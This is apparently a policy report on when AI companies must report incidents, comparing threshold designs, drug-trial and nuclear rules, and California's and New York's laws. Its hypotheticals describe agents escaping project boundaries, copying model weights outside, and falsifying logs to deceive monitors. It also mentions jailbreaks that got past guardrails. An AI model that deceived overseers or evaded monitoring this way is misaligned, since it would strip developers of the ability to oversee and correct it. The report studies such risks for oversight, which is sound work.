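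The designs work better together. A company could use contradictions as its main trigger, add a severity level for events that no claim covers, and keep the response rule for events that neither catches. Combining the designs would produce more reports than any one of them, so the company would need to set each trigger carefully.

### Ortega's preparatory phase

Ortega's national security case is the fullest published version of a contradiction rule. In the proposal's "preparatory phase", companies define incidents ahead of time by writing this case. In the "rapid response phase", the agency that receives a report coordinates any emergency containment. The agency can later investigate the causes and order companies to improve their safeguards.

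Like any safety case, a risk review rests on evidence. For example, a company might claim that its model would not help amateurs carry out cyberattacks, and cite a "human uplift" study in which novices were no better at finding vulnerabilities with the model than without it.

Ortega defines an incident in two slightly different ways. In most of the paper, it is an event that weakens a claim, but in one passage it is an event that "weakens the evidence for a claim or argument chain". Suppose staff discover that the novices in the uplift study used an outdated copy of the model. Nobody has misused the system, and the claim may well be true, but the company no longer has good evidence for it. Only the second definition clearly covers this discovery.

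The second definition fits a review-based threshold better, because the leaders approved the model based on that evidence. But it would also cover many routine corrections, and a 24-hour deadline for reporting a spreadsheet error would be unreasonable. A company could report lost evidence within two weeks, for example, and keep the 24-hour deadline for events in the world.

Ortega gives a hypothetical example of spear-phishing (sending fraudulent messages tailored to particular people). A company has admitted that its model could help with a cyberattack but claimed that its guardrails are robust against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). It then finds that someone has used the model to prepare to spear-phish electricity grid employees. Staff examine the usage logs, reread the company's case for its guardrails and conclude that the event weakens it. Six hours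 after the discovery, they telephone the agency, which warns the grid's operator.

Twenty days later, the agency investigates and finds that the attacker used a new jailbreak to get past the filter. It requires the company, and others that had overlooked spear-phishing, to amend their cases. It also requires companies to test future models against similar jailbreaks before release. The amended cases change which events those companies must report, so one incident can tighten the reporting threshold across the industry.

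The company in this story had not foreseen spear-phishing, but the event was still reportable because the claim about guardrails was broad enough to cover it. Broad claims can therefore be useful, as long as staff can check them. Staff can check whether someone jailbroke the model far more easily than whether the model poses an "unacceptable" risk.

If a company claims that its guardrails are robust, a literal reading would make every successful jailbreak reportable, even one that produces harmless text. People jailbreak public models all the time, so the company would need to limit the claim to dangerous requests or state how often it expects the guardrails to fail. Ortega leaves open how actively companies should search their logs for incidents. This matters a great deal, because a company that never searches won't find incidents that weaken its claims.

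### Eight gates and a severity scale

Gomez and colleagues designed their framework to decide when an incident needs an international response, not when a laboratory must tell its own government, but it is still a useful model for a severity rule. Assessors apply eight criteria in a fixed order. They escalate incidents that need international coordination, issue alerts about incidents that other countries should know of, and discard the rest.

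1. **Cause.** Was AI a causal factor? If the evidence is unclear, assessors keep the case open while they investigate.
2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude the system, as the EU AI Act does for military systems? The framework adds no exclusions of its own.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights of a dangerous model leaked without confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down a system? One "yes" means escalation.
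4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors treat them as a single cluster.
5. **Harm.** Is there harm of a recognised kind, and does it reach level 4 or 5 in any category? If so, they escalate.
6. **Spread.** Has the harm reached a second country, or will containing it require action abroad? Again, they escalate.
7. **Permanence.** Will irreversible damage in one country have consequences in others? This too leads to escalation.
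8. **Near-miss.** Did someone narrowly avert harm of level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If so, they issue an alert.

The severity scale has five levels: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). Minor harm is limited and easy to put right, while substantial harm requires intervention. Severe harm is serious and may last. Catastrophic harm is widespread and possibly irreversible, and includes deaths and major infrastructure failures. Assessors score each kind of harm separately, so an incident might get a 3 for privacy and a 2 for financial loss.

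The gates place immediate triggers before any measurement of harm, so a company that has lost track of its model's weights doesn't have to wait for someone to misuse them before reporting. Gomez and colleagues would reserve such triggers for cases in which there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Public health officials similarly treat a single case of smallpox as an immediate trigger.

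Assessors group related incidents before scoring them, because a thousand small incidents scored separately would each rate as minor, even if their combined harm was serious. To find related incidents, they look back about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as a software component, and 60 days for a similar pattern of use or affected population. They look back 90 days for cases where different companies' models independently show the same behaviour, because such patterns take longer to notice.

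A laboratory could use most of this for reports to its own government. The gates about other countries would then determine whom else to warn, rather than whether to report. The near-miss gate would need to be wider, since Gomez and colleagues discard a near-miss if the failure could affect only one company's system. They accept that a national authority might still want to follow up on such a near-miss, and the company's own government usually would.

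### What the scenario tests found

Gomez and colleagues applied the gates to ten cases, asking what evidence assessors would have had at different times. They then changed the facts to see whether the outcome changed. Five cases were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded.

The framework worked best for distinct, serious events. In one, a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. None of the immediate triggers applied, because Anthropic kept control of its model throughout, but the case still escalated because the harm scored 4.

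The near-miss gate also worked well. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. Moltbook secured the database within hours, so the actual harm scored only 2 or 3. Because malicious use could have raised the score to 4 or 5, the case still led to an alert.

The assessment of an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India stopped at the first gate because nobody had confirmed that the suspect used AI. Gomez and colleagues also assessed a hypothetical version in which a model had helped produce the ricin, and that case escalated immediately. The result therefore depended on the suspect's chat history, which assessors would have had to get from the police or the AI company.

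The severity scale performed badly on harm that builds up gradually. At the peak in January 2026, users of xAI's model Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues give these images a combined score of 3 in their detailed walkthrough, but 4 to 5 elsewhere. In the walkthrough, the case escalates only because the harm had spread to at least twelve jurisdictions. Their scores for psychological harm among chatbot users also vary, from 3 to 4.

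These researchers had no obvious stake in the outcome, yet they gave scores on both sides of the cut-off. An employee of the company responsible could honestly choose a 3.

Part of the problem is that distress and emotional dependence don't fit the scale's description of severe harm, which is based on tangible outcomes. Assessors also cannot combine a 3 for privacy with a 3 for civil rights to reach a 4. Gomez and colleagues call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. A contradiction rule would have avoided the scoring problem in the Grok case, but only if xAI's reviewers had claimed the model would refuse such requests.

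Another discarded case shows that the two designs can treat a failed safeguard very differently. OpenAI's systems flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the police, and the user later carried out a school shooting in British Columbia. The framework discards the case at the first gate because AI was not a cause of the shooting. Whether a contradiction rule would require a report depends on how the review was worded. If the reviewers had relied on staff to alert the police to dangerous users, the shooting would show that this safeguard had failed. If they had relied on staff only to apply OpenAI's internal test of credible and imminent risk, which the conversations reportedly did not meet, there would be no contradiction to report.

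The tests also showed that the grouping periods can expire too soon. Analysts connected the parts of a Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened, and the framework has no way to reopen expired periods. A single company can reliably match only technical causes, because the other patterns appear across several companies' reports. A laboratory's own rule should therefore group events by technical cause and leave the wider patterns to whoever receives reports from all the laboratories.

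Some harms never become distinct events. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the company reported this as an incident every week, officials would soon stop reading the reports, but without any reports they would not learn if the problem got worse. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies agree on a baseline and report an abnormal rise above it, much as banks monitor losses from fraud.

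All these results are tentative, because there were only ten cases and the people who designed the gates also applied them. Most of the cases were already notorious, so the tests are better for finding what the framework would miss than for estimating how often routine laboratory work would trigger it. A numerical example is more informative about false alarms.

### Choosing a count

The invented company's reviewers claimed at most 1 boundary violation (an action outside the agent's own project) per 10,000 runs. The company makes 2,000 runs a week. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it should expect an average of 0.2 violations a week, so most weeks will have none and an occasional week will have one.

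A single violation in 2,000 runs is five times the permitted rate, but it could be due to chance. The Poisson model, a standard formula for rare, independent events, gives the probability of exactly k events as e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!, where λ is the expected number. At the rate the reviewers claimed, λ is 0.2, so the chance of no violations is about 82% and the chance of one or more is about 18%. If the true rate is ten times what they claimed, λ is 2 and the chance of one or more rises to about 86%.

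| Report at | Chance of a report in a week if the claim is just true | Chance of a report if the rate is ten times higher | Chance of missing the higher rate that week | False alarms a year if the claim is just true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 18% | 86% | 14% | About 9 |
| 2 or more | 1.8% | 59% | 41% | About 1 |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 32% | 68% | About 1 in 17 years |

With a cut-off of one, the company would send about nine reports a year about an agent behaving as the reviewers predicted. A cut-off of three would almost eliminate false alarms, but in any given week the company would miss a tenfold rise about two times in three.

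If the company misses a warning one week, it can still catch it the next, when it counts again. At the tenfold rate, it would send its first report after an average of 1.2 weeks with a cut-off of one, 1.7 weeks with a cut-off of two and 3.1 weeks with a cut-off of three. A cut-off of two therefore looks best for minor violations, because it delays the first report by only about half a week compared with a cut-off of one and avoids eight or nine false alarms a year.

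The cut-off also affects how seriously officials should take a report. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the true rate is the one claimed and a 10% chance that it is ten times higher. A report should raise that 10% to about 35% if the cut-off is one, about 79% if it is two, and 97% if it is three.

The company can detect a higher violation rate more reliably by also counting over a longer period. In five weeks it makes 10,000 runs, so it should expect one violation if the claim is only just true and ten if the rate is ten times higher. If it reports at four or more violations, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.9%, nearly the same as for reporting at two in a week, but the chance of missing the higher rate falls from 41% to about 1%. A longer count also catches violations that occur once a week and so never reach the weekly cut-off.

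Severe events need a different rule. If the agent copied the model's weights to an outside server and committed no other violation that week, the company would not have to report it under a cut-off of two. At the tenfold rate, about 27% of weeks would contain exactly one violation.

A severe event should be reportable the first time it happens, because waiting for a second would gain little. Reviewers would presumably have approved the agent only if they thought severe events were far rarer than ordinary violations. If they had claimed a rate of at most 1 in a million runs, the company should expect no more than 0.002 a week, and reporting the first would cause at most about one false alarm every ten years. Even a false alarm would involve a real leak of the model's weights, which a government would want to know about whether or not it disproved the claimed rate.

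These calculations assume that the company sees every violation. If its monitor catches only half, the chance of reaching a cut-off of two when the true rate is ten times what the reviewers promised falls from 59% to 26%. If the monitor catches one in ten, a tenfold rise looks the same as the promised rate. The company can correct for this by dividing its count by the share of planted violations the monitor catches. But an agent that hides its actions will be harder to catch than a planted test, so the corrected figure will probably still be too low.

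The Poisson model also assumes that violations happen independently, but agents that share a model and a faulty setting are likely to go wrong together. If violations always came in groups of five while the average rates stayed the same, and the claim were only just true, a group would appear in about 4% of weeks and exceed all three cut-offs. This would raise the chance of a false alarm with a cut-off of three from 0.1% to about 4%. At the tenfold rate, a group would appear in only about 33% of weeks, so even a cut-off of one would miss the higher rate in most weeks.

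In this case, a cut-off of one, two or three gives the same result. The company should instead count separate causes, grouping incidents as Gomez and colleagues do, and score the severity of each group as a whole. Without that score, a fault that sent 500 agents outside their projects in one afternoon would count as one violation and fall below a cut-off of two.

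## Industries where a company's own risk document decides what is reportable

The invented company's rule would be new for an AI laboratory, but drug companies and nuclear operators have followed similar rules for decades. In both industries, whether an event is reportable can depend on what the company wrote about its risks beforehand. Publicly traded US companies follow a looser rule for cyberattacks and decide for themselves whether an attack is important enough to disclose. The drug and nuclear rules work mostly like a contradiction rule, while the cyberattack rule is closer to a severity rule.

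### Drug trials

Before anyone tests a new drug on people in the United States, the trial's sponsor, usually the drug's maker, writes an investigator brochure. The doctors running the trial use it to learn what is known about the drug, including which harmful reactions to expect.

In the Code of Federal Regulations, *IND safety reporting* (21 CFR 312.32) requires the sponsor of an investigational new drug (IND) to send an expedited report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and to every doctor testing the drug, if a reaction is serious and unexpected and there is evidence that the drug caused it. Serious reactions include death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the sponsor's investigator brochure does not list it, or lists it only in a milder or less specific form.

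Suppose a brochure lists raised liver enzymes and hepatitis, and a volunteer then develops liver necrosis, the death of liver tissue. The sponsor must report the case because the brochure covers only milder liver problems. If the brochure had listed liver necrosis, a single case would not normally need an expedited report. The sponsor would still have to report a clinically important increase over the listed rate, much as the invented AI company would have to report too many boundary violations.

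The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report after it determines that the information qualifies. For an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, it has 7 calendar days from when it first receives the information, so it can't gain time by deliberating. The FDA's summary, *IND Application Reporting Safety Reports*, counts the 15 days from first receipt too, which is stricter than the regulation's text. A sponsor that spent three weeks deciding whether its drug had caused a reaction could therefore meet the deadline in the regulation but miss the one in the summary.

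The sponsor submits the brochure to the FDA with its application to start the trial, and the agency then has 30 days to object. The FDA does not formally approve the brochure, but it can halt a trial if the brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.

A sponsor could game this rule by listing so many reactions in the brochure that none would be unexpected. The regulation partly prevents this by still treating a reaction as unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as something that similar drugs cause, or that the drug's pharmacology would predict. Padding the list also makes the drug look dangerous to the doctors and volunteers whom the sponsor wants to recruit. An AI rule could include a similar restriction on general warnings. A sentence in a risk review saying that language models sometimes exceed their instructions should not make a particular model's break-in "expected".

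The sponsor also cannot decide alone that an event is not serious, because an event counts as serious if either the sponsor or the trial doctor considers it so. However, the sponsor decides whether the evidence suggests that the drug caused the event, and a sponsor that wanted to avoid a report would find it easier to dispute the cause than the seriousness.

In practice, the better-documented problem is that sponsors report too much. The FDA rewrote the regulation in 2010 partly to reduce uninformative reports. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), by Jarow and colleagues at the FDA, examined the results. The agency's cancer office had received an average of about 17,700 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and only 14% of the reports in a later sample were informative. This is unsurprising, because a sponsor can get into trouble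 for leaving out a report but risks little by sending a useless one.

Many useless reports arise because people in trials are often already ill. The death of one patient with advanced cancer reveals very little about the drug. The regulation therefore treats events differently depending on how often they happen without the drug. One case of angioedema, a sudden swelling under the skin, can be enough for a report because it is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs. For events that are common among such patients, the sponsor should compare the treated group with a control group and report the events if the treated group has more of them. If deaths are the trial's main measured result, the sponsor ordinarily reports them as the trial's plan provides, unless there is evidence that the drug caused a particular death, for example through a severe allergic reaction.

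The 14% figure says nothing about under-reporting, because a sample of the reports that the FDA received cannot include those that sponsors never sent.

### Nuclear power

Each US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how staff may run the plant. The operator can propose changes to these specifications, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve them. A longer safety analysis report describes the accidents the plant should be able to withstand and how it would do so. The NRC reviews this report before it licenses the plant, but the operator can make many later changes without NRC approval.

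Nuclear plant operators make urgent notifications under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) and send fuller written reports under the *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73). Several of the triggers refer to the plant's specifications or safety analysis.

| Event | Urgent notice, after occurrence | Written report, after discovery |
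|---|---|---|
| Staff depart from the specifications in an emergency, as the rules allow | 1 hour | 60 days |
| Staff shut down the reactor because the specifications require it | 4 hours from the start of the shutdown | 60 days, once they complete it |
| The plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours | 60 days |
| Staff run the plant in a way that the specifications prohibit | None for the breach alone | 60 days, with some exceptions |

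An unanalysed condition is one that a nuclear plant's safety analysis did not cover. Suppose the analysis assumes that at least one of two emergency pumps would survive any flood, but an engineer then notices that a burst pipe would submerge both. Even though no pipe has burst, the operator must notify the NRC within eight hours if the gap significantly degrades safety. This rule is the clearest legal precedent for making a company report a near-miss because its risk review was wrong, though the word "significantly" leaves the operator some discretion.

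The nuclear rules also address the main weakness of response rules, which is that a company may avoid a pause to avoid a report. Nuclear operators have less reason to do this. Suppose the specifications require an operator to shut down the reactor if a backup generator is out of service for more than 72 hours. Once that limit passes, the operator must report either the shutdown or, if it keeps the reactor running, a breach. A laboratory's review could similarly state in advance when staff must pause an agent, and the reporting rule could cover both the pause and a failure to pause.

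Under the trigger for lost safety functions, an operator need not report the failure of one component if duplicate equipment in the same system was available and could do the job. But the operator must report a single cause that disables two independent channels of a system that removes heat from the reactor. An AI company with two monitors might adopt the same distinction, reporting a flaw that made both miss violations but not every violation that one missed and the other caught.

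An operator could try to avoid a report by changing the reference document. The written-report rule seems to encourage this by exempting a past breach if the operator revised the specification before discovering the breach and the new version permits what happened. The exemption is tolerable in nuclear power because the NRC has to approve the revision. Without that approval, a laboratory could relax a claim before checking its past logs and avoid reporting any breach that the new version permits.

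A more practical way to avoid reporting problems is not to look for them. The best check on this is the NRC's own staff on site. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency* that each plant typically has two resident inspectors, and other inspectors visit throughout the year. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an NRC staff member told her, and some of it was significant. In March 2026 the agency was nevertheless proposing to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, although officials said the resident inspectors would stay.

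Operators have also misled the NRC. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's operator agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million and acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about earlier inspections. Neither the reporting duty nor the approved reference document prevented this.

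The industry mostly complains of the opposite problem, too many reports, and the regulator has partly agreed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut reports of events with "little or no safety significance". In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, asked the commission to abolish immediate notices for all events short of an emergency. The commission told its staff in 2021 to start work on new rules, and its draft would have removed only some of these notices. By February 2026 the commission had merged this work into a wider reform that staff hoped to finish in November, according to its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026).

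Another proposal would give operators more control over the safety analysis itself. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use calculated accident probabilities to show that a plant change needs no prior approval. Operators could also change some of their methods of analysis without asking, if the NRC had approved their programme for validating such methods. This may well be sensible engineering, but it would also give operators more influence over what they must report, because whether a condition is "unanalyzed" depends on the analysis.

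### Cyberattacks on public companies

In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, the form on which companies announce important events between regular financial reports. A company has four business days to disclose a "material" cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The disclosure is public, though the Attorney General can postpone it if it would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

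The four business days start when the company itself determines that the incident is material. If a company discovers a break-in on Monday, March 2, and concludes on Friday, March 20, that it is material, the deadline is Thursday, March 26, more than three weeks after the discovery. The company must make its determination "without unreasonable delay after discovery", but there is no fixed limit on how long it can take.

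The SEC does not approve a company's criteria for materiality in advance. Companies describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk, but they need not publish their threshold for calling an incident material. If a company uses a document to decide, it may be an internal scoring sheet that no outsider has seen.

A company can therefore delay its report by deciding slowly. When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave examples of unreasonable delay. A company may not put off the meeting of a board committee that would make the decision, or change its incident procedures during an attack to give itself more time. The SEC can punish these delays only if it learns of them. The second example would apply equally to an AI laboratory. If its policy gave staff two days to score an incident, it should not be able to extend that to two weeks after an embarrassing one.

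Some companies have disclosed more than the rule required. In January 2024, Microsoft filed under Item 1.05 after Russian hackers read some of its senior leaders' emails, though it said the attack had not materially affected its operations. Other companies made similar filings. That May, the director of the SEC's corporate finance division asked companies to disclose such incidents under a different item so that investors would not mistake them for material ones.

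Other companies had disclosed too little, at least under older rules. In October 2024, the IT company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already stolen gigabytes of its data. These cases suggest that leaving the decision to the company produces both errors, though they don't establish how common either is.

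### Mandatory and voluntary reporting in nine industries

Wei and Heim examined US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, drugs, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as death or serious injury. For severe AI incidents, they suggest that companies might report in stages, as nuclear operators already do, with a short notice soon after discovery and details later.

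They also found that companies take advantage of unclear thresholds. US road-safety regulators once did not specify clearly which defect documents carmakers had to hand over. The carmakers denied that there were defects or that the defects affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the exact problems the regulators had identified.

A precise threshold can also fail if it has a gap. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from cyber reporting, and companies did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The hypothetical AI company's rule has a similar gap. The company must report if its agent logs in to a system with customers' data, but perhaps not if the agent reads the same data in a backup copy that needs no login.

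Voluntary channels can collect what mandatory rules miss, but their record is mixed. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1975 and has received more than two million reports. NASA does not regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. Rail regulators copied the design for a system that NASA also runs, but only 23 of 800 US railway companies took part. Wei and Heim are unsure whether the aviation model would suit AI. They point out that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data, and that the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other programmes.

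Several reporting channels together can reveal more incidents than a single channel. A study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other channels contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

Of Wei and Heim's findings, those on near-misses matter most for review-based thresholds. In one hospital study they cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that up to 300 near-misses occur for each harmful event. Wei and Heim consider near-misses valuable for learning and note broad agreement that people should not be punished for reporting their own. Most near-miss reporting systems are voluntary, though they accept that a government could make them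 mandatory.

If AI had close to 300 near-misses for each harmful event, a duty to report all of them would be unworkable. The nuclear rules suggest a compromise in which companies must report near-misses that reveal a serious gap in their safety analysis and can choose whether to report the rest. Even those requirements would need revising over time, since the NRC has spent much of the past 26 years considering which reports to drop.

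### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The comparison holds best where people other than officials depend on the document. Trial doctors need an accurate brochure to care for their patients, and reactor staff need limits they can work with. A laboratory's leaders likewise need a candid review to decide whether to go ahead with a model. If the review's only important reader were a government agency, the laboratory would have good reason to keep it vague.

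AI laboratories can establish the cause of some incidents more easily than drug companies can. If an agent uses a stolen password, the laboratory can usually confirm this from its logs, whereas a drug company may need a control group to rule out a patient's underlying illness. Reports of such AI incidents should therefore be useful more often than the FDA's 14%. This advantage disappears when the harm happens to a user. If someone becomes psychotic after months of talking to a chatbot, the company faces the same uncertainty about causes as the sponsor of a cancer trial.

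The comparison fails first because AI companies approve their own risk reviews. The FDA can stop a trial over a bad brochure, and a nuclear operator cannot change its technical specifications without the NRC's approval. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary frameworks, the company's own leaders decide whether the review is good enough. A review-based threshold for AI would therefore currently be more like the SEC's rule than the other two. The company would set the standard and control when it decided that an event met it, with no independent doctor or resident inspector to disagree.

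Drug companies and nuclear operators also understand their hazards much better than AI laboratories understand theirs. A doctor can judge whether an investigator's brochure that lists hepatitis covers liver necrosis, because medicine has established how the two conditions differ. The nuclear rules can name emergency diesel generators and cooling systems because engineers know which equipment prevents a meltdown. AI researchers have no comparable catalogue of hazards. If an AI rule made every unexpected event reportable, the early reports would probably be numerous, and many would be filed more because reviewers had failed to anticipate the event than because it was dangerous.

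Approving each review would help with vague claims, but it would be slow. A reactor's specifications can stay much the same for years, while a laboratory may change a model or its permissions several times in a month. The NRC's July proposal points to a possible solution, in which the regulator approves the company's process for validating its methods instead of examining every change. An AI regulator could approve the way a laboratory tests its claims and let the laboratory update them itself. But AI laboratories do not yet have an agreed way to show that a safety test predicts how a model will behave in use, whereas nuclear engineers can check their models against decades of experiments and operating data.

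## What California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that make frontier developers report certain AI incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's reporting duty is slightly older, but its regulator could not enforce it until August 2026. All four laws also lead companies to assess their models' risks and send some of the results to officials. Unlike the drug and nuclear rules, none of them makes an event reportable simply because it contradicts the company's assessment. One clause in the state laws comes close to doing so, and a European code of practice can oblige a company to revise its assessment after an incident.

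### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident". The full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as any of four events:

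- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

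A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

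These definitions leave out a great deal. If a foreign spy copies a model's weights, the company need not report the theft until somebody gets hurt. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider version of the same item that includes property damage or loss, but the reporting duty doesn't use it. The law also doesn't define "loss of control". The case of the clinic patient who took a weekly drug every day would probably not count, because the model misread a label and did not escape anyone's control. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no case so far of an AI agent breaking out of its limits has clearly met the states' definition.

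A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item shows that incidents inside the company count. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 gives the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The duty applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover every near-miss. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory and gets into the control system of a chemical plant, but no one has been hurt yet. As the statute is worded, the 24-hour duty would apply only if the agent had also deceived its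 developer in the way the law describes, though any responsible company would call the plant immediately regardless.

California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from large frontier developers of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, that is at most 0.2% of revenue, and for the leading laboratories it is far less. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

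### Deception and "materially increased" risk

The deception clause, which does not require harm, is the closest any of the state laws comes to a review-based threshold.

Suppose an agent that writes software inside a laboratory uses more computing time than its task allows, then edits its own activity log to hide this from the monitor. Staff find the altered log a week later. The agent has deceived its developer and subverted the monitoring, and nobody was testing it for deception. The company's duty to report the event therefore depends on whether the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

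One engineer might argue that it does not, because the agent was hiding a trivial overrun in computing time, which does not suggest a danger to 50 people. A colleague might reply that the company let the agent work unsupervised only because it trusted the monitor, and that an agent able to fool the monitor about computing time could fool it about something worse. Both readings of the clause are reasonable, but the colleague's is stronger if the company's risk review relied heavily on the monitor.

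The law does not specify the baseline against which risk must have "increased". It might be the risk from earlier models, or the risk the company had previously estimated. The verb "demonstrates" favours the company's estimate, because an altered log is usually evidence that a model was already more dangerous than people had thought, rather than a cause of new danger. The risk review is the natural record of what they thought.

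If that reading is right, the review affects what a company must report, much as an investigator brochure does in a drug trial. A company would find it hard to deny that the risk had increased if its review said that the agent never tampers with logs, but it could argue that the event was within its estimate if the review expected occasional tampering and explained why other safeguards would contain it. That argument would be fair if the review had been specific. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the drug rule's protection against general warnings, so a company could try to rely on a vague statement that "models may sometimes behave deceptively".

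The clause applies only when an agent deceives its developer, so it would not necessarily cover an agent that breaks out of its test environment by brute force. It also would not cover lies to outsiders, such as those an agent told in the UK institute's exercise. The exemption for tests covers only evaluations meant to elicit this kind of deception, so a company could probably not rely on it if an agent falsified its logs during a test of its hacking skills.

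### Summaries of internal risk reviews

SB 53 separately requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential. According to the legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure of the assessments.

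Large developers must already have a process for these reviews, since SB 53 requires their public frameworks to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a format for a single internal-use report designed to satisfy California, New York and the EU. It recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would often be sooner than SB 53's quarterly schedule requires.

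However, companies send the summaries on a fixed schedule. Suppose a company tells the office on April 1 that its internal agents cannot reach the internet, and on April 10 one of them harmlessly fetches a weather page. This is not a critical safety incident, so the company doesn't have to report it. The next summary is due on July 1, 82 days after the fetch, and the law doesn't require it to list any false claims in the April summary. If the company has fixed the fault by then, the new summary might describe only the improved safeguards.

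The provision on summaries mentions "written updates, as appropriate". Grammatically, these updates seem to concern the schedule, though one could also read the phrase as requiring an update when a summary turns out to be wrong. Either way, "as appropriate" leaves the decision to update largely to the company.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The April summary would not break this rule if the company wrote it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The company could not safely repeat the claim after April 10, but the rule does not clearly require it to correct an honest mistake before the next summary.

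A company can choose to tie incident reporting more closely to its internal risk reviews through its own published framework. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, and the state can seek the same $1 million penalty if they don't. If a framework promised to notify the Office of Emergency Services within 24 hours of any event that disproved a reason for approving a model, the state could enforce that promise. California could then have a review-based threshold for that company without passing another law.

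Companies have little incentive to make such a promise, since a competitor that promises nothing faces no penalty. A company could also withdraw the promise without any official's approval. It would only have to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislators insisted on a 72-hour deadline and a duty that also covers incidents a company reasonably believes have occurred. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

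The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word, along with its definition of catastrophic risk and its 24-hour duty. The points above about deception and stolen weights therefore also apply in New York. New York's scope is slightly narrower. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York exempts academic institutions and covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, whereas SB 53 has neither limit.

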